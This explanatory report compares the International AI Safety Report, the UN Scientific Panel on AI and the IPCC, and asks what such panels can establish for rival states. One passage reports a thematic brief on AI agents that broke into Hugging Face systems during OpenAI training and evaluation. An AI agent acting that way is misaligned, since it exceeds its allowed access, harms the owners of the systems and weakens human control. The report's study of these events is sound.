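# International scientific panels on AI: the International AI Safety Report, the UN Scientific Panel, and what they can establish for rival states

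## What are the scientific panels on AI, and what problem between states are they meant to ease?

Two international bodies assess the science of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, a series that grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. Both review existing research and tell governments what it supports, but neither runs laboratory experiments or makes rules. They do this while the states that lead in AI compete over it and have little reason to believe each other's claims.

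### The two bodies

The governments that met at Bletchley Park wanted a common base of evidence on advanced AI, and the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) was the result. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and leads a team of more than 30 writers, who have full say over the text. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, comments on their drafts. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered, in order to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, where scientific understanding is weakest, and to complement the broader assessment then taking shape at the UN.

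The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN Panel is to produce one summary report a year and thematic briefs on subjects the members think need them. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, where the UN Panel presents its annual report. Its remit covers the opportunities, risks and social effects of AI, but not military uses. The idea came from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. According to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington, that body spent nearly a year mapping the gaps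 in international talks on AI and concluded that the talks needed a factual basis grounded in science.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit call for the series that becomes the Safety Report |
| May 2024 | An interim Safety Report appears, shortly before a second summit in Seoul |
| September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which promises a scientific panel on AI |
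| January 2025 | The first full edition of the Safety Report appears |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly establishes the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325 |
| February 2026 | The second edition of the Safety Report appears; the term of the UN Panel's members begins |
| July 2026 | The UN Panel publishes its preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva |
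| September 2026 | The UN Panel publishes its first thematic brief |

The UN Panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that experts write for governments, without doing new experiments. The best-known assessments are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments approve the summaries of its reports. Experts gather the published studies on a question, decide how much weight to give each, describe where the results agree or conflict, and note what nobody has studied yet. An assessment therefore always lags somewhat behind its subject. The second edition of the Safety Report came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025, a short delay for an assessment but a long one for a field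 that changes as fast as AI.

The Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations, and the General Assembly asked the UN Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A ministry can learn from an assessment how often a given safeguard has failed in tests, but it must decide for itself whether to require that safeguard.

This makes an assessment much weaker than three other things that newspaper readers may confuse it with. One is a regulator, which decides what companies may do and can penalise those that disobey, as a medicines agency does when it keeps a drug off the market. The UN explainer, UNRIC's *AI explained*, describes the UN Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

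Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have the right to visit nuclear plants, check records and take measurements. Nothing in resolution 79/325 entitles the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to enter a data centre, demand a company's test results or examine an unreleased model. The Panel's thematic brief of September 2026, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dealt with the sort of event that an inspectorate would investigate. AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision) had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was training and evaluating them. The brief drew on what the two companies had disclosed, on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and on wider research. The Panel did not send its own investigators.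 The brief also described how other dangerous industries handle such events and left governments to choose among the options.

Finally, unlike a treaty, a scientific assessment creates no obligations between states. The UN Panel's preliminary report includes a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the United Nations or any government, and does not change any state's position on existing agreements.

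On 23 November 2026, when both panels were well established, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks at a summit in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted states to develop the framework within a year, with independent oversight, and said that countries needed credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents. These are the functions of regulators, inspectorates and treaties. Scientific panels may inform them, but Guterres's call suggests he knows the panels do not perform them.

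### Which kind of AI

Most of what follows concerns general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. For example, a single model behind a chatbot or agent can summarise a contract, write a program and answer a question in chemistry. Narrow AI does one thing or a few closely related things, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The line between the two is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues count some models that predict protein structure as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind or designing new peptides. The UN Panel's wider brief includes narrow systems, but it too has made general-purpose AI its main topic.

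A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The definition is relative, so a frontier model of 2024 is no longer one. Outsiders may not know where the frontier is. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public, so a university researcher studying the best publicly available model may not be studying the most capable one.

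### What neither side knows, and what one side hides

The case for such bodies starts with a problem that any single government would face. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects comes in slowly. A government that acts early may adopt rules that are useless or harmful, while one that waits for firm evidence may act too late. Both bodies call this the evidence dilemma. The UN Panel's press release, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted at length, also described governments making consequential decisions based on sources that change rapidly and often conflict.

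Rivalry makes this worse. Safety measures can slow development, and Bengio and colleagues observe that countries may face a trade-off between safety and speed, particularly if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable measures. Suppose two competing governments are each willing, in principle, to hold back some dangerous line of work if the other does the same. Before agreeing, each will want to know how dangerous the work is, how far the other has got, and what the other would do once the agreement was signed. An outside expert can help much more with the first question, which is about the work itself, than with the other two, which are about the rival.

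Suppose two neighbours have an old beech tree on the line between their gardens, and it has begun to lean. Felling it would be expensive, and they are arguing over whether to do it and how to split the bill. Neither knows whether the tree will survive the next winter, which makes this a case of shared uncertainty. They can hire a tree surgeon, who tells them both the same thing, and each then knows that the other has heard it. They may still argue over whether to fell the tree and who should pay, but no longer over what condition it is in.

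One of the neighbours plans to sell their house in the spring and has kept quiet about it. The tree surgeon can't discover this by examining the tree. Such private information, which one side has and the other lacks, matters a great deal to the bargain, because someone who is about to leave may agree to anything that delays the bill until summer.

The case is harder if the same neighbour cut through several of the beech's roots last year while laying a drain, then filled in the trench. The neighbour now has private information about the tree itself. A tree surgeon who examines only what is visible above ground may write a careful and honest report that is wrong, and only the neighbour will know it.

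States share an uncertainty about AI, above all about how dangerous future systems will be, and no government is hiding the answer, because no one knows it. Bengio and colleagues report that gaps in scientific understanding mean even frontier companies cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, or give solid, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harm.

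Private information is a different obstacle, which Bengio and colleagues call information asymmetries. A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. Bengio and colleagues add that these asymmetries would remain even if researchers closed the scientific gaps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) similarly says in its preliminary report that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

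Both passages are about companies and the public rather than rival states, but the distinction can be extended to states fairly easily. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. What an American company keeps to itself is hidden from Beijing too, though Washington may be able to find out more. The same is true in reverse for Chinese companies. Each state also has private information about what its armed forces and intelligence services are doing with AI, and the UN Panel is not allowed to examine AI for military purposes. The strength of an unreleased model is the standard example of private information between rivals. It is also evidence about the danger itself, since the most capable models are the ones whose behaviour everyone most wants to understand.

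### What a review of published research can reach

A panel that reviews published research can reduce some of the uncertainty that states share. Much of what a government does not know about AI has been in print for months. If officials in two capitals have been reading different studies or trusting different advisers, an assessment can bring both up to date with the research. It gives them what the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on the page for its *Preliminary Report*, calls a "common scientific starting point". Where the research is missing, the experts can only say plainly that nobody knows. That has some value when one side has been claiming that the matter is settled, and it may prompt somebody to do the research.

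If a government hears from its rival that some line of AI research is too dangerous to pursue, it will wonder whether the warning is a trick to slow it down. The same warning is harder to dismiss if it comes from a group that includes scientists from both countries. The UN Panel has two members from the United States, two from China and one from Russia, though none of them speaks for a government.

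The panels have no right to see private information, and it does not usually appear in the literature they review. Some may reach them indirectly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the Safety Report's second edition, and a reviewer with inside knowledge can steer the writers away from a mistake. But a company can correct a draft without revealing how it knows, and readers in a rival state cannot tell what it chose not to correct. The brief on the Hugging Face breach was possible because the companies had made disclosures and METR had investigated. If everyone involved had kept silent, the UN Panel would have had very little to review.

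A scientific assessment of the danger may help bring rival states together, but it will not necessarily do so. Models of bargaining suggest that the effect of shared knowledge depends on what the parties learn and what they still hide from each other. The question about the two bodies is therefore what they can establish that rival governments will both rely on. Relying on a finding here means being willing to give something up because of it, not just welcoming it or quoting it in a speech. A government must be willing to do this knowing that its rival has read the same finding and may have information that is not in it.

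## How does the IPCC work, and what did the proposals for an AI version take from it?

Most people who proposed a scientific panel on AI had the IPCC in mind. Governments set it up in 1988 to review the state of climate science. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, closely links its six assessments to high-level agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, which helps explain its appeal. The IPCC is unusual in that governments commission the review, comment on drafts and negotiate the wording of the summary with the scientists who wrote it. Few of the AI proposals adopted the whole arrangement, and one left governments out altogether.

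### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC's members are countries, and 195 governments belonged in 2021, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The IPCC uses "the Panel" to mean the delegates of those governments meeting in plenary, not the scientists. The governments elect a Bureau of experts to run the work. Three working groups divide the work by subject. One covers the physical science, one covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to it, and one covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit the warming.

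A report starts with a scoping meeting. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate people to attend, the Bureau of the relevant working group chooses among them, and the meeting drafts an outline. The plenary then decides whether to produce the report and agrees on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Some governments already try to steer the content at this stage. Drawing on observation of plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how delegates have opposed the words "fossil fuel" in an outline because oil-producing countries wanted attention directed elsewhere.

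The Bureau also chooses the authors from lists submitted by governments and observer organisations, though it may add people it knows through their publications. It tries to balance disciplines, regions, men and women, and new and experienced authors. Each group of lead authors should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more. The 2021 physical science report had 234 authors from 66 countries.

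They write a first draft from the published literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. Outside experts, who nominate themselves, then have at least six weeks to comment, and normally eight. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that the authors revise the text in response while drafting the summary for policymakers. Governments and experts review both documents for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments. Every chapter has two or more review editors, who check that the authors have taken account of every comment. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the comments and the authors' answers. Carbon Brief (2021), a climate news site, put the number of comments on the physical science report at more than 70,000. Before the report is finished, governments also comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.

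Delegates then spend about a week going through the summary line by line while the authors sit on a podium and respond, a procedure with few parallels in other international bodies. De Pryck describes how the meeting handles a disputed sentence. If a few delegations object, the chair sends them to huddle with the authors at the back of the hall. If many object, a contact group meets in a separate room, co-chaired by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. When the sentence returns to the plenary, silence counts as agreement. If the dispute continues, the IPCC can record the dissent in a footnote or in the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence.

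Bommasani says the scientists can veto changes that do not reflect the science. This is roughly right for rewording, since De Pryck notes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it altered a statement without the authors' consent, but less so for deletion. Governments nearly removed a paragraph on climate justice from the fifth assessment's synthesis report, which combined the findings of the working groups, and became more cooperative only when the authors threatened to resign.

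Governments do not approve the wording of the main report, which can run to 1,300 pages. They "accept" it, meaning that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced. Changes to the summary can still affect the main report, because authors may revise chapters after acceptance where they need to match the summary. The process gives governments a summary that each of them has approved, and diplomats generally expect such a text to stand when climate negotiations resume. People disagree about whether that is worth the time spent and the sentences removed.

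An IPCC assessment takes years. The IPCC selected authors for its seventh assessment in August 2025. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables that governments considered in October 2026. In all of them, the physical science report would appear in April or May 2028, and the last of the three working group reports between September 2028 and July 2029. The gap between the last evidence and publication is also longer than the Safety Report's. For the 2021 physical science report, the IPCC closed the literature at the end of January that year, and governments finished approving the summary in August.

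The governments could not agree on any of the four timetables, their sixth failure in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They are divided over whether all three reports should be out before a review of climate action under the Paris Agreement ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in wanting the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. In December the governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Since the IPCC works by consensus, a minority of governments can hold up the timetable as well as the wording.

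### Confidence and likelihood

A summary for ministers has to convey how sure the scientists are, but readers differ on how much certainty a word like "likely" implies. The IPCC therefore uses what it calls calibrated language. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, which the IPCC used again in its sixth assessment.

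One scale expresses confidence, a judgement of how well founded a finding is. A team of authors rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses these ratings, without a formula, to choose one of five confidence levels from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues say the result should not be read as a probability.

The other scale, for likelihood, does express probability. Authors should normally use it only where they have high or very high confidence in the estimate.

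| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (used less often) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The fifth assessment found it "extremely likely", meaning a probability of at least 95%, that human influence had been the dominant cause of the warming observed since the middle of the 20th century. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* compares this with the equivalent statement in the sixth assessment, which uses a word from neither scale. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* says it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming. But the sixth assessment's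 statement that people have warmed the planet is also a more modest claim than the fifth's statement that they caused most of the recent warming, which accounts for part of the extra certainty.

Many questions are answered without a percentage. If scientists understand a quantity poorly or cannot measure it, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe the evidence and the agreement without assigning a level of confidence. If the direction of a change is known but not its size, authors may be able to add a level of confidence. If they can give a range, they may also be able to give a likelihood, and only the best-understood quantities get a full probability distribution. "About as likely as not" means a probability of roughly a third to two thirds, and authors may not use it to hide that they don't know. Because committees tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, Mastrandrea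 and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins.

An AI panel could adopt these scales immediately, but it is much less clear whether it would often have grounds to use their upper parts.

### The panel that became a partnership

Canada and France made an early attempt at an IPCC for AI. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced a joint statement on 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) committed both countries to "human-centric" AI grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. They also called for an international study group of experts from government, industry and civil society. The group was meant to become the global reference on AI, according to *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on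 Artificial Intelligence*, a press release reposted by Mila, a Montréal research institute.

The planned Franco-Canadian body was soon named the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, echoing the IPCC, but its purpose was different. Under the mission statement from the Prime Minister of Canada, it was to support and guide the responsible adoption of AI in line with the values in the joint statement. It was meant to promote a particular vision of AI, whereas IPCC authors are supposed to be neutral about policy. Companies were to take part alongside scientists and governments.

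Canada and France announced the mandate in December 2018. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community* (2019), Cédric O, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, was still describing efforts to bring in other countries, especially from the G7. The United States was the last G7 member to join, in 2020. By the time the body started work in June of that year, it had become the Global Partnership on AI. The announcement, reproduced in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, describes the partnership as fulfilling the 2018 appeal.

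Like the IPCC, the partnership had governments as members, but only 15 at first, and neither China nor Russia was among them. Its experts worked in groups on particular subjects, with support from centres of expertise such as one in Montréal. It did not produce a regular assessment of the whole field, and governments did not approve its experts' findings line by line. Its membership was probably the greater limitation for rival states, because a Chinese official had no more reason to trust the partnership's reports than those of any other group of American allies and partners.

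### New designs after ChatGPT

Interest in an IPCC for AI revived in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. That July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four institutions that might manage advanced AI, including a Commission on Frontier AI. Its eleven authors included Bengio and several employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They counted the Global Partnership's expert reports among the early efforts to build consensus, but expected rapid progress in AI to call for more.

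Ho and colleagues' commission would be intergovernmental, like the IPCC, and would assess benefits as well as risks. It might study how AI could help poorer countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, or which capabilities have both civilian and harmful uses. They left open whether governments should approve the text. If legitimacy was the main concern, the commission could copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval. But they also wanted a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers with national interests to defend, which is hard to maintain when governments approve the text.

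Ho and colleagues did not expect the commission to do much about rivalry itself. In a table that matches functions to goals, they mark "no" for consensus-building under managing geopolitical risks, and "yes" only for monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as advanced chips. But they think consensus could help indirectly, because states that broadly agree about a danger may be more willing to join an arrangement that includes monitoring.

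In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* for an International Panel on AI Safety. They borrowed the IPCC's model of regular, independent scientific assessment for governments. The panel would report on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and what might come next. They wanted computer scientists and other researchers to lead it, not diplomats or political appointees, which left little room for a plenary of governments like the IPCC's. Its emphasis on safety also gave it a narrower scope than the Commission on Frontier AI.

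In 2024, with the interim Safety Report already published to work from, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and their co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School recommended several complementary reports with different contributors, since states differ in what they care about and what they know. According to the summary in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a UN panel would cover both risks and benefits to engage as many member states as possible, and would involve policymakers as the IPCC does. The Safety Report would continue separately and concentrate on the risks of advanced AI. The IPCC tries to be expert and inclusive in a single document, whereas under this plan the Safety Report could go ahead even if diplomatic disagreements delayed the UN panel's report.

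In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended an international scientific panel in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Members would serve in their personal capacity. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on areas where AI could serve the public interest, and special reports when new risks emerged. The proposal kept the IPCC's global reach and wide scope, but the panel's experts would not represent governments and it would publish far more often. A separate negotiation determined the version that the General Assembly adopted in resolution 79/325.

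Before the General Assembly created the UN Panel, Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, looked to a different sort of institution: NeurIPS, the leading annual conference on AI research, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes between gathering evidence and forming a consensus about it. The Safety Report gathers evidence, and Bommasani considers it the best synthesis available. Nobody was organising the work of forming a consensus, which would mean bringing together researchers who disagree and having them argue until they have settled what they can.

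Bommasani values the IPCC's broad search for experts, preference for discussion over voting, calibrated terms for remaining disagreement, and practice of informing policy without prescribing it. Under the proposal, governments would neither nominate the participants nor approve the result. The plan begins with cheap pilots, including a working group that meets throughout the year, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The suggested topics are narrow, including which tests of AI models are good enough for a law to rely on and whether rules should apply to models above a certain amount of training computation, such as the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a Biden administration executive order.

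### Thin science, industry evidence and speed

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their proposed commission would have little research on the risks of advanced AI to draw on, whereas a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. The climate scientists whom governments nominate belong to an established discipline, so a nominee who bends the findings to suit a ministry will have to answer to colleagues. Ho and colleagues doubted that AI had a discipline strong enough to provide this protection against political pressure. They suggested that the commission could stimulate the missing research through conferences and research agendas. It could also begin by developing a common conceptual framework, as the equivalent body for biodiversity had done.

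Bommasani answers the charge that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently as well, and that sustained effort brought them together. But the IPCC's summary did not call human influence on warming unequivocal until 33 years after the panel was founded, so the precedent is not very reassuring about timing. Bommasani is more persuasive about the value of agreeing on smaller things. Experts differ over how dangerous it is to release powerful models openly, for example, but the first full edition of the Safety Report found wide agreement that they should assess marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open model adds to what already exists. That shared method at least lets them know what evidence would change their minds.

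The science of AI risk has grown since 2023 but remains unsettled on the questions a panel would most need answered. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model the risks. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail and assigning a probability to each step. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, where nobody can draw up a complete list. Without one, it is hard to justify terms like "very unlikely" for a catastrophe. A careful panel would often have to stop at "limited evidence, low agreement", which gives ministers little to act on.

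Seeking consensus may also distort a panel's findings. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that IPCC reports favour quantified, expected outcomes because experts can agree on those, and so risk playing down extreme possibilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues had tried to guard against this by encouraging authors to report on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. An AI panel could follow the same advice, but experts disagree most about AI's extreme risks, so the panel would have to report the disagreement rather than wait for it to be resolved.

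Critics also worried about the influence of industry. Bommasani concedes that companies are heavily involved in NeurIPS, since they employ many attendees, take part in its leadership and provide much of its funding, and that they have an obvious interest in AI policy. The proposed remedy is conflict-of-interest rules like those the conference already uses for reviewing papers. Such rules can keep employees from judging their employer's products, but they don't address results that a company never publishes. Ho and colleagues, discussing a separate proposal for a joint research project, warned that safety researchers might struggle to get enough access to advanced models. IPCC authors may also use industry reports, but much of their knowledge of the climate comes from weather stations and satellites run by public agencies, whereas AI companies own many of the tools used to study AI.

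Ho and colleagues also feared that wide representation, though desirable for legitimacy, would make meaningful consensus harder to reach. Bommasani argues for building consensus among researchers and away from governments, citing the change in the US position between two AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris, then US vice president, told the Bletchley Park summit that the full spectrum of AI risk needed attention. Two years later her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

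The proponents made their largest concession on speed. Ho and colleagues accepted that AI might change too quickly for a commission on the IPCC model, and that lighter advisory panels with less political authority might work better. The UN advisory body proposed quarterly digests and special reports, and Bommasani proposed a year-round working group. All these designs save time by not asking governments to agree on every line, but a government that dislikes a finding can then truthfully say it never approved it.

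## Who writes the International AI Safety Report, and under what rules?

The Safety Report relies less on government approval than most of these designs do. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the final wording, so no plenary can delay it. No government has signed the text either, so an official in Washington or Beijing has to judge whether to trust it by who wrote it and under what rules.

### A mandate in instalments

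On 2 November 2023 the countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support what was then called a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the writers to summarising the best existing research and identifying priorities for further research. They would not recommend policy or regulation, and they would publish before the next summit. As host, Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the work and promised a secretariat. Twenty-nine countries and the European Union (EU) took part in the summit, including the United States and China but not Russia. New Zealand did not take part but later nominated an adviser too, bringing the number of countries to 30.

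None of this created a permanent institution. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules for a single report in two instalments, both due in 2024. The secretariat was to explore what might follow. The first instalment was the interim report of May 2024. The second was delayed until January 2025 and became the first full edition.

By then the participating countries had agreed to continue. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Britain would keep the secretariat until the countries agreed on a long-term international home for it, and Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. A UK government press release added that discussions under the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the Network of AI Safety Institutes, among others, would inform the choice. When the second edition came out a year later, Bengio was still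 chair and the secretariat was still in London and Montréal.

### Who does what

Under the 2024 rules, the chair decides the report's scope, who writes it and what it says, including the final wording. No single person has that much power at the IPCC. The UK government drew up the rules for the first report only, but its page on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still presented them in July 2025, when work on the second edition was under way.

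Bengio appoints the writers, who come mostly from universities and non-profit research groups. The second edition had 33 writers. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French computer science institute, were the lead writers, and three chapter leads worked under them. Only 13 of the 33 had also written for the 2025 edition. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who led that edition, advised Bengio while he planned the second and then stayed on as consultants.

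The chair also picks the senior advisers, well-known researchers who guide the writers and review their drafts. The second edition had 24, including Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree in public about how dangerous AI is likely to become, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, the Montréal research institute. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the UK had provided "operational support" in this way. The secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the Expert Advisory Panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the chair on whom to appoint and on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. This advice could leave some room for British influence, and the British state also owns the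 copyright. But Bengio wrote in his forewords of 2024 and 2025 that the UK had agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

Each participating government chooses its own member of the Expert Advisory Panel. Brazil and Chile chose academics, Singapore and New Zealand chose officials, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. The members' feedback is only technical, and they do not endorse any policy. According to the July 2025 panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, they also have a duty to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

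### From draft to publication

Sections of the second edition, such as the one on cyberattacks, went through several rounds of comment. The writers drafted each section from existing research, and outside specialists in the subject then read the early draft. The rules required high-quality sources but allowed work that had not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to rely on peer-reviewed work alone. An asterisk in the bibliography marks any paper published by an AI company or written mostly by company employees.

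Next the section went into a consolidated draft, which was sent to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Bengio considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate. Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared, with Bengio presiding, and sees a near-final version before publication.

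In a note to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion cannot have covered the government nominees, since Sony's Kitano was already among them. Bengio also invited companies to submit evidence for the next report, because they were responsible for most of the recent advances and did research that the writers were citing anyway.

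Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition and 18 reviewed the 2026 edition. OpenAI was added in 2026. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of AI models, reviewed only the 2025 edition, and no other Chinese developer replaced it, which is a small setback for a report meant to be read in Beijing.

Five of the civil society organisations that served as external reviewers of the second edition, including the Carnegie Endowment and SaferAI, also had someone on the writing team. This overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, but it makes the review a weaker check than the IPCC's, where any expert can volunteer to comment.

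Companies and government nominees commented on drafts of the 2025 edition, and the writers took up some of what they said. Under the rules, none of these reviewers could insist on changes, but the UK government's page on the edition is too strong in describing it as free of any "industry or government influence over the content".

### What happens to a disagreement

Where experts in the field disagree, the writers must say so and present the debate objectively. If members of the Expert Advisory Panel disagree, Bengio and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides. A member who still objects to the near-final version may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix, but cannot block or delete anything.

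The interim report has an appendix of this kind, headed "Differing views", with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee. In one, he objected that the tone was too negative and might leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the other, he asked for future versions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information, along with regulation that might limit the harm. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. But in the second edition, which has a narrower scope, Bengio and colleagues list human rights among the concerns they leave to others.

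Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a "Differing views" section in its contents, but this is only weak evidence that the members agreed. Adding a differing view is optional, and a member whose government has not approved the text has little reason to object on the record. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, states that its contributors still disagreed on questions "minor and major" about what AI can do, how risky it is and what would help.

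Readers also see less of the debate behind the Safety Report than behind IPCC reports, because the IPCC publishes its review comments. The Safety Report's rules require the secretariat to collate the panel's comments but not to release them, so an American official can't find out what the Chinese nominee objected to or whether the writers changed the text in response.

### Who was on the lists in 2025 and 2026

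| | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, as the editions count them | 75 | 96 | over 100 |
| Countries with a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Organisations with a nominee | EU, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Companies reviewing drafts | none | 14 | 18 |

The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The totals in the first row are much larger than the number of people who wrote the text. The 96 experts of January 2025, for example, were the chair, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel.

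The United States dropped out before the second edition. Its nominee in January 2025 was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and in July the UK government listed Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. The United States seems to have left late, since *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still gave the number of countries as 30 in November. Three months later, the abstract of the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gave it as 29, and the list of countries inside no longer included the United States.

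Otherwise the panel was fairly stable. Of its 33 members in January 2025, 25 were still on it in February 2026. Australia, France, Ireland, Kenya, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates and the OECD had each changed their nominee. Those who left included Seoighe, who wrote the only two dissenting notes in the interim report. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has been China's nominee for all three reports. Russia has never had a nominee, although the UK government published a Russian translation of the 2025 executive summary.

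American scientists kept working on the report after their government left, and the writers of the second edition included researchers from Stanford, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. Far fewer of the writers have worked in China, though Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, has contributed to every edition. By leaving, the United States gave up its nominee, an official who saw the drafts before publication and whose task was to promote the findings at home. Even a country that keeps its nominee commits to nothing, because a disclaimer in each edition separates the text from the views of the governments that supported it.

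### The Key Updates

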